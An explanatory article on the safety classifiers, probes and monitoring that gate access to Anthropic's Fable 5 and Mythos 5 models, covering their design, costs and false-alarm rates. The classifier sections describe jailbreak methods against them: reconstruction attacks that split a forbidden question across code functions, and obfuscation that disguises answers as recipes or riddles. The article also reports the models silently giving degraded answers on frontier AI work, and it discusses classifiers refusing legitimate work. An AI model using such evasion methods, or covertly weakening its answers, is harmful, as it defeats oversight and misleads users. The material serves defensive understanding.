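# Safety classifiers and round-the-clock monitoring as conditions on access to frontier AI models

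## Why some models are released only with safeguards and monitoring

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the American AI company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, are two versions of one large language model. They have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, though separate automated systems called safety classifiers read each conversation and stop the model from answering on certain dangerous subjects. Mythos 5 runs with some of those classifiers switched off, and Anthropic offers it only to users it has approved. Anthropic also monitors both versions by keeping records of use for a time and searching them for misuse that can't be detected from a single request.

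In its launch post, Anthropic (June 2026) wrote that without safeguards people could use the model's skills to cause serious damage. It also reported that the classifiers did not intervene in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions, and that in those sessions the public version performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The rate of intervention varies by user, since a biologist will trigger the classifiers far more often than a novelist. OpenAI similarly reserves unrestricted use of its models' hacking skills for vetted researchers and partners, as Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

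### The capabilities that caused concern

Two abilities worried Anthropic most: breaking into software, and advanced biology.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, describes several tests of Mythos 5's ability to find vulnerabilities and write exploits, run with the safeguards off. In one, the model received 50 categories of crash in an old version of the Firefox browser and had to turn them into exploits that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. It produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the company's most capable public model.

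The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a short description. Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. So the new model's advantage was greater in turning flaws into working attacks than in reproducing known flaws. Opus 4.8 often got partway to a Firefox exploit but rarely finished one.

These are laboratory results, and the Firefox test left out the browser's process sandbox and other defences that a real attacker would face. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried Mythos 5 on simulated company networks. On one network, the model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. It never completed the attack on a similar network with basic security measures, though it usually came close. Neither network had active human defenders. The institute judged that the model can attack small,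 weakly secured company networks once it is inside them. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, which is for models that still need human input to carry out large operations, but added the new classifiers anyway.

The evidence on biology is more limited and harder to interpret. Anthropic paired six biologists with doctorates, each with an expert in using language models, and gave every pair 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered strain of rice blast, a crop disease. Three pairs included specialists in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all of the specialists on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. The trial was very small and the task was protective, but the result is relevant to weapons because a shortage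 of expertise is one of the main barriers to a well-funded group developing a new biological weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not replace a world-leading specialist in most respects, because it was weak at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious mistakes. But Anthropic called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

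These abilities are dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends, so a developer can't simply train them away or block them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. Researchers developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In security work, a defender who wants to repair a flaw and an attacker who wants to use it to get in both have to find it first, and up to that point their requests may be word for word identical.

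It is hard to tell a dangerous request from a legitimate one by looking only at the request, and a capable attacker will make it harder by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research. Anthropic responded at launch by blocking almost all biology questions to Fable 5, knowing that most of the people asking them had done nothing wrong. It argued that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. Releasing a model with safeguards gives programmers, lawyers and everyone else outside the restricted fields access sooner, but people in those fields get a worse product for a while.

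Anthropic had been moving towards this arrangement for a year. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Its earlier protections against weapons-related requests included training models to refuse. ASL-3 added wider monitoring and real-time classifiers, which at first targeted only biological weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company called this a precaution, because it had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need the new safeguards. On April 7, 2026, it went further and withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public altogether. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), only partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation,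 and over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, could use it for defence. Anthropic said then that wider release of models at this level would require safeguards able to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. Nine weeks later it judged that it had them, and released Fable 5. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated November 9, again describes one underlying model in a public and a restricted form.

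### Three layers of protection

A model like Fable 5 has three layers of safeguards, which act at different moments. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes the combination as defence in depth, meaning that no single mechanism is perfect but an attacker has to get past all of them.

The innermost layer of protection is refusal, which the developer builds in by training the model to decline certain requests. This needs no separate system. But because the safeguard is part of the model itself, a user whose prompts overcome that training meets no further obstacle if there are no other safeguards.

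Safety classifiers form the next layer. They are separate AI systems, usually smaller than the model they guard. During the conversation, a classifier checks the user's input together with the model's output and blocks the answer if it flags something as dangerous. Someone who persuades the main model must therefore also get the same words past a second system with a different job.

Monitoring is the last safeguard and the broadest, since it looks back over many requests, sessions or accounts. Someone might ask for a map of a company's network on Monday, help with a login script on Wednesday and a way to move files quietly on Friday. Each request could come from a system administrator, and only the sequence suggests a plan to break in and steal files. In its help page on Covered Models, its label for models subject to special data rules, Anthropic says it keeps data because some misuse is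 visible only across many requests. A classifier also has to decide while the user waits, whereas a monitoring system working on stored records can take longer, use more computing power and judge more accurately. However, it cannot stop the answer it is examining, because that answer has already been sent.

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, any refusals Anthropic trained into one are also present in the other, and the company retains and reviews data from both. The public model therefore differs from the restricted one almost entirely in its classifiers, and the safety of releasing it publicly depends heavily on how well they work.

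Classifiers can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that the classifier flags, such as a student's question about how viruses spread. A false negative is a harmful request that it misses. Both can happen by accident, but users can also deliberately get around safeguards with a jailbreak, a way of prompting that persuades the model to do what it shouldn't, deceives the classifier or does both. Most jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one particular answer. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Developers fear this kind most because an attacker can keep using it through every stage of a long project, such as building a weapon. For that reason, Anthropic said when it announced the ASL-3 safeguards that they were meant to stop users from extracting long chains of working instructions, not to hide single, commonly available facts such as the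 chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a fallback that sends requests flagged by a classifier to a less capable model, initially Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. In Anthropic's own apps, this happens automatically and the user sees a notice. Developers who use the model's main API get a block and a stated reason by default, but can turn the fallback on.

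It matters that users are told when a classifier intervenes. Fable 5's classifiers also covered two subjects largely unrelated to hacking or pathogens: attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, and work on building frontier AI systems. When users sought help with frontier AI work, Anthropic at first made the model's answers worse without telling them. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, recounts the anger that followed; the policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile". Within two days Anthropic had replaced it with the ordinary, visible fallback. The Batch's editors still objected to the restriction itself, arguing that a supplier should not stop customers from building products that might compete with its own. That objection is fair, and it can't be met with the argument for blocking bioweapons. Anthropic said it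 worried that faster progress by rivals would produce equally risky systems without equivalent safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe that risk was.

### Two kinds of round-the-clock monitoring

Developers and journalists use phrases like "24/7 monitoring" for two activities that have little in common.

One form of monitoring is automated traffic analysis. Software continuously scans what users send and what the model returns, without needing staff on duty, and flags what looks like misuse. This raises questions about privacy because nearly all the users it monitors are doing nothing wrong.

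The other kind of monitoring is having staff watch for incoming reports. On June 30, the day before it restored Fable 5 after a suspension, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit any jailbreaks they found once the model was back, and said it was creating a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock. Without such a team, a serious jailbreak reported late on a Friday could spread all weekend before anyone at the company saw the report. But the team can act only on what somebody reports, and a criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret. Readers can't tell from an announcement of this kind of 24/7 monitoring how closely a company watches its traffic, since a company could have either kind without the other.

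### What "condition on access" can mean

Safeguards can be a condition on access in three senses, which differ in who sets the condition and who has to meet it.

A developer may set a condition for itself before it releases a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules, commits it not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it has measures in place that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic made a decision of this kind in April, when it refused to release Mythos Preview. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports its most recent one. On November 30 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such conditions can restrain a company, and they cost it sales. But the company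 itself decides whether it has met them, and it can change its mind. When Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4, it said that it might remove them if further tests showed the model did not need them.

Fable 5 users have to accept the classifiers, automated review and, by default, the retention of their prompts and answers for at least 30 days. These terms apply wherever the model is sold, including through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic has temporarily let some business customers opt out of retention, but not out of the classifiers. Mythos 5 users also need Anthropic's approval. Anyone who finds the terms unacceptable can use an older or weaker model for most tasks, but not for those that only the strongest models can do.

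Governments can also impose conditions, which bind the developer whether or not it agrees. Three days after the June launch, the US government placed export controls on both models, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone until the end of the month. While the controls were in force, the company worked with officials on a stricter classifier. When Fable 5 returned on July 1, the government's demand also affected ordinary programmers, because the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

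## How a safety classifier screens a conversation

A safety classifier has to check an answer while the main model is still writing it. Chat and coding products stream text, meaning they display it as the model produces it, so a check that ran only at the end would either come too late or delay every answer. The classifier also has to run on all traffic, nearly all of it harmless, and the added computing makes ordinary use more expensive. These two constraints explain most of Anthropic's design choices since 2025.

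Anthropic's researchers described their method in two papers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) showed how to turn a list of written rules into a classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found ways around such classifiers and replaced them with a system that is harder to evade and needs far less computation. Both papers deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic has since built its classifiers for hacking requests in the same way.

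### From written rules to a trained classifier

The researchers start with a plain-English document, which they call a constitution, that lists the kinds of content the classifier should block and allow. (Anthropic uses the same word for a different document, which sets out the values it wants Claude itself to have.) In the chemical-weapons version, Sharma and colleagues forbade help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. They explicitly allowed lists of common medications, explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The list of permitted subjects was essential because the classifier refused too much without it.

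Anthropic's equivalent rules for hacking, published after it restored Fable 5, sort requests into four categories. Prohibited use includes ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems and ways to get past antivirus software. High-risk dual use includes writing exploits and penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone attack its systems to find weak points. Fable 5's classifiers should block both categories. Scanning publicly accessible systems counts as low-risk dual use. Anthropic expects to allow many requests in this category but still blocks a large share to be safe. Debugging, log analysis and taking malware apart to see how it works count as benign.

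Anthropic acknowledges that whether a penetration test is legitimate or criminal depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation, and a classifier can't check either. The rule on finding vulnerabilities also depends on facts outside the conversation, because Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help find flaws that other widely available models can find, but not flaws that only Fable 5 could find. So the right verdict on a request may change when a competitor releases a better model, even if the request stays the same.

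Next, the researchers need many labelled examples. Sharma and colleagues generated theirs with a helpful-only model, a language model that has not been trained to refuse. It wrote questions across all the categories in the constitution, then both harmful and harmless answers to each question. Another language model removed the cases in which the helpful-only model had refused anyway. This approach lets the developer respond quickly to a new danger by adding a category to the constitution and generating new examples, without waiting for real misuse to accumulate.

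A classifier trained only on straightforward English questions would be easy to evade, so the researchers then varied the examples, a step known as data augmentation. They translated the text into other languages, paraphrased it, changed the standing instructions that accompany a conversation, inserted the text into known jailbreaks, and combined several of these changes. These changes preserve the meaning, so a forbidden question keeps its label even when it is paraphrased in French and set inside a role-play.

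The researchers also automated part of their red-teaming by giving the helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaks and asking it to invent new ones, including attacks that unfold over a long conversation. To balance the hostile material, they added harmless prompts and answers that they collected from outside contractors, not from customers' conversations.

Anthropic builds its newer hacking classifiers in a similar way. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model from July 2026, the company started with exchanges that break its rules, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worry it most, and repeatedly added attacks from automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with software tools, because such tasks make widespread abuse possible.

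The researchers use these examples to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further for a specialised job. They also tried giving the rules to a general-purpose model and asking it for a verdict each time. Fine-tuning let them fix particular weaknesses by adding examples, and a small specialist model needs less computing than a large generalist one. Larger classifiers, more training data and more kinds of augmentation generally improved detection at a fixed rate of false alarms.

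A trained classifier outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system blocks. A developer can make the same classifier stricter or more lenient by changing this threshold, without retraining it. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false positives. One of those limits allowed an increase of at most 0.5% on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

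### Separate checks on the prompt and the answer

The 2025 system used an input classifier to read the user's prompt and an output classifier to read the model's answer. The output classifier produced a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word). If any score rose above the threshold, the system cut off the answer.

Training a classifier to score unfinished text is awkward, because the labels apply to finished text. The examples record whether a whole answer is harmful, but not at which word it became so. Sharma and colleagues trained the output classifier to predict, from each partial answer, the label of the full one. In simplified notation, they minimised

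loss = λ × N + Σ BCE(y, p(t))

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and p(t) is the probability of harm that the classifier gives after t tokens. BCE stands for binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when the classifier is confident and wrong, and the sum runs over every token in the answer. N is the ordinary penalty for failing to predict the next word. It steadies the training, and λ controls how much it counts.

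The two natural choices for p(t) are the classifier's current score and its highest score so far. Using the current score keeps training stable because every token contributes to the learning. Using the highest score is closer to how the system works in practice, since the system can't undo a decision to stop an answer, but the classifier then learns only from the single highest-scoring token, and training can become erratic. The researchers blended the two, starting with the current score and shifting steadily towards the highest score until the change was complete three-quarters of the way through training.

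Both classifiers were built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, and protected the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users, a large increase for a company that serves millions of people, most of whom will never trigger the safeguard.

The design also had a structural weakness in that neither classifier processed the whole exchange. The input classifier screened the user's prompt before the model responded, and the output classifier screened the response without access to the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues describe two kinds of attack that exploited this.

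Reconstruction attacks scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through harmless material. In the paper's example, the prompt contains code with several small functions, each returning a word or two. The user asks the model to join the words and answer the question they form, so the question never appears whole in the prompt.

Obfuscation attacks disguise the answer instead. For example, red-teamers got models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings" or to give instructions as a riddle. On its own, the answer looks like cooking or wordplay, and only a reader who has also seen the prompt can tell what it really describes.

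Sharma and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. They trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to set up a code or to make the answer unintelligible without the question. But the input classifier then had to recognise every such scheme in advance, and if it missed one, the output classifier had little chance of catching it.

### Reading the exchange as a whole

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first assesses the prompt alone. Then, as the answer streams out, it assesses each new batch of tokens together with everything before it, including the prompt. The system stores the results of processing earlier text so it doesn't have to reprocess that text for each batch.

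The new classifier is an ordinary input classifier that the researchers ran on the conversation as it grew, and it worked without special training. They had expected it to do better against reconstruction attacks because the model often reassembles the hidden fragments as it starts to answer, and the result tends to look like the ciphers that input classifiers already learn to block. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt as with the older pair of classifiers.

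The exchange classifier gave better protection than the two-classifier system but took about 50% more compute to run, because a Haiku-sized model now had to read the answers. In the researchers' version of the older design, a smaller model had done this. The rest of the paper is largely about reducing the compute needed.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so examining all of them closely would waste compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small model that needs little compute screens every exchange. If it flags one, the system sends that exchange to a larger, more accurate model, and only the larger model can block the answer.

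If the small model wrongly flags a recipe for bread, the larger model reviews the exchange and lets it pass, and the user notices nothing. The first stage can therefore flag exchanges on weak evidence. The researchers set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their own red-teaming collections, even though this meant passing about 10% of all traffic to the larger model. The threshold needs to be low because the larger model reviews only the exchanges that the small one flags, so the cascade can't catch an attack that its first stage misses.

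The small model was about a third of the size of the large one and used about a third of the computing to read the same traffic. The small model read everything, while the large model read only a tenth of the traffic and so used a tenth of the computing it would have needed to read it all. The first stage therefore accounted for about 77% of the total. The whole system used 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from changes other than the cascade, since an updated large classifier with a more efficient software pipeline would have cut computing threefold on its own.

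Since the small model now made up most of the bill, the next step was to find something cheaper to put in its place.

### Probes

A separate classifier has to process the conversation from scratch, even though the main model has just processed it. A probe reuses that work by using the main model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its successive layers compute for each token. Activations contain information about the text, including a good deal about whether the exchange is harmful.

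A linear probe is about the simplest classifier there is. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

z(t) = w · a(t) + b

p(t) = σ(z(t)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

Here a(t) is the list of activations at token t. In the best version, it includes the activations from every layer of the model. The probe learns only the weights w and the constant b. The score z(t) is a logit, which has no upper or lower limit, and the function σ converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, 2 to 88%, and −2 to 12%.

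The probe takes far less computation than a separate classifier. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google that could serve as a separate classifier, uses about 8 billion, or more than 20,000 times as many.

Trained in the obvious way, though, a probe makes poor decisions during streaming, and the researchers changed the training in two respects.

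One problem is that single tokens can produce freak scores. An alarming word in an innocent sentence may send the logit up for an instant, and in a streaming system one high score is enough to stop the answer. During training, therefore, the researchers replaced each logit with the average over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

s(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

Suppose 15 tokens have logits of −2 and one has a logit of 8. On its own, the 8 would indicate near-certain harm, but the average over all 16 tokens is −1.375, a probability of about 20%, so the answer continues. Harmful instructions usually span many tokens, which keeps the average high. In live use, the system replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, which blends each new logit into a running score. This has a similar effect, and the system only has to store one number instead of 16.

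The other problem also arises because the labels describe whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations open with the same harmless paragraphs about laboratory safety, but the user later asks for help with a weapon in only one of them. If both are equally common in the training data, an ordinary loss function pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. A probe trained this way would give every discussion of laboratory safety about a 50% probability of harm.

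Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this by giving each position in the text a different weight in the loss:

loss = Σ v(t) × BCE(y, σ(s(t)))

v(t) = e^(s(t)/τ) / Σ e^(s(u)/τ)

The formula for v(t) is a softmax, which makes the weights add up to one and gives most of the total to the positions where the probe's smoothed score is highest. (In the lower sum, u runs over all the positions in the exchange.) The constant τ controls how uneven the weights are. A very small τ would put almost all the weight on the highest-scoring position, and a very large one would weight all positions almost equally. The researchers set τ to 1, so a position with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3.

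This lets the probe give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty, even when the conversation later turns harmful. It needs to score high only where the harm appears. In a conversation that stays harmless, a high score at any position dominates the loss and is heavily penalized. That suits streaming, where one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. When the researchers removed the smoothing or the weighting, more stored jailbreaks got past the probe, and it did worst with both removed.

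Despite its simplicity, the probe did better than the small first-stage model on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, and almost as well as the larger classifier, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a reason not to let it block answers by itself. A probe also depends on the activations of one particular model, so only someone with access to those activations can run it. An outside company that uses Claude through an API can add its own classifier, but not its own probe.

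### Combining the scores

In the final system, the probe watches every exchange as the model writes. When its score passes a threshold, the system calls in the Haiku-based classifier and combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Here is an example with invented numbers. A student asks why nerve agents are so poisonous, and the model begins to explain their effects on the body. The probe gives a logit of 2.0, which is high enough to escalate the exchange to the classifier. The classifier gives −3.0 because the explanation is textbook material. The final score is 0.55 × 2.0 + 0.45 × (−3.0) = 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the answer continues if the developer has set the blocking threshold at zero. If the classifier had given a less confident score of −1.0, the final score would have been 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65. The system would then have stopped the answer,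 even though the classifier's own score rated the exchange as more likely harmless than not.

The probe therefore selects exchanges for a closer look and also contributes to the final score, where it carries slightly more than half the weight, with the rest going to the stronger model. The researchers justify combining the scores by saying that a probe and a text classifier tend to make different mistakes. On red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores matched the Haiku-based classifier's less closely than another text classifier's did. If an attacker's wording gets past one, the other may still flag it. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, and it used less compute.

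In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system ultimately flagged 0.05% of requests. The second stage therefore cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges it received from the probe.

The table gives the computing cost of each design, with the researchers' version of the older two-classifier system set at 100.

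| Design | What reads the exchange | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output classifiers | One model reads the prompt, a smaller one the answer | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One model reads everything | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | A small model reads everything, a larger one about 10% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | A probe covers everything, a separate model reads about 5.5% | 3.5 |

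The paper's headline 40-fold cut in compute is relative to the exchange classifier, which used the most compute of the four. The cut is about 29-fold relative to the two-classifier system. If that system still added roughly a quarter to the compute needed to run the main model, the final one adds less than 1%. This is a rough estimate, because the classifiers and the models they protected differed between the two papers. Still, the compute required is largely no longer a reason to leave traffic unscreened.

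### Current designs at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic still uses a probe as the first stage in its 2026 models. On Claude Opus 5, a probe screens all traffic for signs of hacking and passes what it flags to a trained language model, which combines its own judgment with the probe's to reach a verdict. Anthropic describes the same two stages for Claude Fable 5.1, the September 2026 successor to Fable 5. However, the weights and the 5.5% escalation rate in Cunningham and colleagues' paper are for the weapons classifier on Sonnet 4.5, and the numbers for the hacking classifiers may be quite different.

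Two models with the same architecture can also behave differently. Fable 5's classifiers were meant to block vulnerability searches that went beyond what other models could do. For Opus 5, Anthropic allows all vulnerability searches in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but the classifiers still block them in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies ship software. Attackers often have only the binary, while defenders usually have the source. Fable 5.1 follows the same rule, but it is better at hacking than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin, which makes its classifiers more likely to intervene.

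According to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026), biology questions that triggered a fallback on Fable 5 do not trigger one on Opus 5, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field. Opus 5 still has the older ASL-3 classifiers against weapons.

OpenAI also screens conversations in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first determines whether the content relates to a sensitive subject such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines only the exchanges that do. Anthropic's researchers instead designed their first stage to look for jailbreak attempts directly.

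Recognising a subject is easier than recognising bad intent, and a topic filter should still work against a new kind of jailbreak as long as the text is recognisably about biology. But the filter sends every homework question about cell division to the more compute-intensive stage, so it saves less compute on a service with many students or scientists. It is also especially vulnerable to obfuscation attacks, which hide the subject. Cunningham and colleagues tested only their own systems, so their results can't show which first stage is better.

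The difference may be smaller in practice. In its account of Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that the probe escalates whatever it flags as "cyber related", which sounds much like a topic filter. Anthropic's system still differs in the source of its signal, because the first stage uses the main model's activations and the final verdict takes them into account.

### What happens after a flag

If the system flags the prompt, the model writes nothing. If it flags the answer partway through, the stream stops, but the system can't take back text that the user has already read. The software that stops the stream therefore matters as much as the classifier. During Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak.

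The fallback in Anthropic's apps is automatic, and the user only has to read a notice, but companies that build products on the API have to handle more of the process themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, explains that the API answers a blocked request with a normal, successful response that gives the stop reason "refusal" and the name of the classifier that declined it. Software that checks only for error codes will therefore miss the refusal and might show a customer an empty or cut-off answer as if it were complete.

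Developers can then retry with another model by having Anthropic's servers do it automatically, using a ready-made component in their own software, or writing the retry themselves. Anthropic doesn't charge for a request that it refuses before the model produces any output. It also refunds the cost of loading a long prompt into the second model's cache, so customers don't pay twice for the same material.

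On most interfaces, flagged requests to Fable 5.1 go to Opus 4.8 instead. This fallback limits what an attacker can gain from them. Anthropic reports that the classifiers intervened consistently across all its tests of hacking ability, which left Fable 5.1 with nearly the same results as Opus 4.8. It concluded that the public model gives no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion holds only when the classifiers intervene, because a jailbreak that avoids being flagged reaches the full model.

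A harmless user can also trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious. The checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including its memory, files, search results and connected tools. A programmer might ask for a routine review of a large project and lose access to the stronger model because an old test file contains exploit code. Screening this material makes sense because an attacker could otherwise put a forbidden request in an attached file instead of the prompt. But the programmer may not know which file was responsible, and the name of a classifier won't help much in finding it.

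Telling users about an intervention also helps attackers, who can reword a request until the notice stops appearing. Anthropic's short-lived practice of secretly weakening answers about frontier AI development would have denied them that feedback. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, quotes a statement that the company had expected the practice to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. But honest users would have been unable to tell a safeguard from a mistake by the model, so they would not have known to switch models or complain about a false alarm.

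## False alarms: where the threshold is set and who bears the cost

A developer who sets a classifier's threshold decides how many harmless requests to block in order to stop a harmful one. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks, but also more harmless requests, such as homework questions. No threshold eliminates both false alarms and missed attacks, because some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones. A nurse who asks how much of a common painkiller would kill a patient may well get a higher score than an attacker who has broken a plan into dull technical questions.

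A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but building one takes time. If the model is finished first, the developer can adjust little except the threshold. Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because they had prioritized resistance to jailbreaks above everything else. They then improved the training and added many more permitted subjects. Under the same weapons rules, the new version refused about 1.74% of traffic. It also stopped more of the attacks in a sample from the earlier red-teaming, although nobody had yet designed attacks specifically against it.

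### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers' thresholds low. In its June 30 account of Fable 5's safeguards, the company says a request must look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers block many requests that Anthropic believes are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

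A lower threshold helps the developer block disguised requests. Suppose a classifier rates requests from 0 to 100, and a plain request for ransomware scores 90. An attacker disguises the request and brings its score down to 60. A threshold of 70 would let the disguised request through, while a threshold of 50 would block it. But the lower threshold would also block every harmless request that scores between 50 and 70, which may include a system administrator's questions about last year's attacks.

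The margin also makes a weak jailbreak less useful. Someone who gets only slightly past the classifiers reaches the probably harmless requests in the margin, not the dangerous ones beyond it. Anthropic put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks it knew of at the end of June in this minor category, though it was assessing its own product.

Much of the margin consists of what Anthropic calls low-risk dual use, such as testing the encryption protocols that protect web traffic, or looking for flaws that other tools can already find. The margin also contains some requests the company classes as benign, a category that includes studying for a security certificate, installing software updates and translating old code into a safer programming language.

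Users and developers may count false alarms differently. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. Suppose a penetration tester with a signed contract asks Fable 5 for an exploit and the classifier blocks the request. The tester would consider this a false alarm because the work is legitimate, but it isn't a false positive under Anthropic's definition because the classifier is intended to block exploits. A count based on that definition leaves out many of the professionals whom the safeguards affect most.

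### Why most flags are wrong

Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier will be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose, using invented figures, that a service handles 100 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest.

The classifier flags 95 harmful exchanges. It also flags 0.05% of the other 99,999,900, which comes to about 50,000. The share of flags that are right is therefore

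95 / (95 + 50,000) ≈ 0.0019, or about 0.2%

For each harmful exchange it stops, the classifier raises about 526 false alarms.

A flag is still strong evidence of harm, because the classifier is 1,900 times as likely to flag a harmful exchange as a harmless one (95% divided by 0.05%). But only one exchange in a million is harmful, so the chance that a flagged exchange is harmful is still only about one in 530.

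Better detection would barely change this. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges, only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.005% of harmless exchanges instead of 0.05%, 1.9% of its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in a million.

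When nearly everyone flagged has done nothing wrong, there is a limit to what a developer can fairly do about a single flag. Sending 50,000 harmless requests a day to a slightly weaker model is a nuisance, but closing 50,000 innocent people's accounts to stop 95 harmful exchanges would be indefensible. For the same reason, falling back to the weaker model is better than refusing the request.

Whether 526 false alarms for each correct flag is acceptable depends on the harm. Most people would accept far more to stop a working step towards a biological weapon. But when a developer widens its safety margin, each extra catch brings many more false alarms than this average. Suppose it lowers the threshold, so that the classifier catches 97 harmful exchanges instead of 95 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest instead of 0.05%. The change stops two more harmful exchanges and adds about 50,000 false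 alarms a day, or about 25,000 for each extra exchange stopped.

### Exchanges, sessions and agent runs

A rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, and for one question it is. Users, however, work in sessions, and an agent can go through hundreds of exchanges on a single job. If the classifier flags each exchange independently with probability 0.0005, the chance of at least one flag in n exchanges is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^n

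At this rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 5% in a session of 100 exchanges and about 39% in an agent run of 1,000 steps. A single false alarm may spoil the run, since a program that doesn't handle refusals may stop, and one that handles them may finish the job with a weaker model.

Rates per session and rates per exchange are not directly comparable, because the conversion depends on session length. By the same formula, if 5% of sessions contain a flag, the rate per exchange is about 0.05% when each session has 100 exchanges and about 0.5% when each has ten.

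Real flags cluster by user and by subject, because somebody who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another. A few people therefore get most of the flags. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions, 40 are by biology students. If the classifier intervenes in all 40 and in ten of the other 960, the overall rate is 5%, but it is 100% for the students and about 1% for everyone else. Sharma and colleagues saw a milder form of this with their chemical-weapons classifier, which raised refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

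### Refusal rates on real traffic

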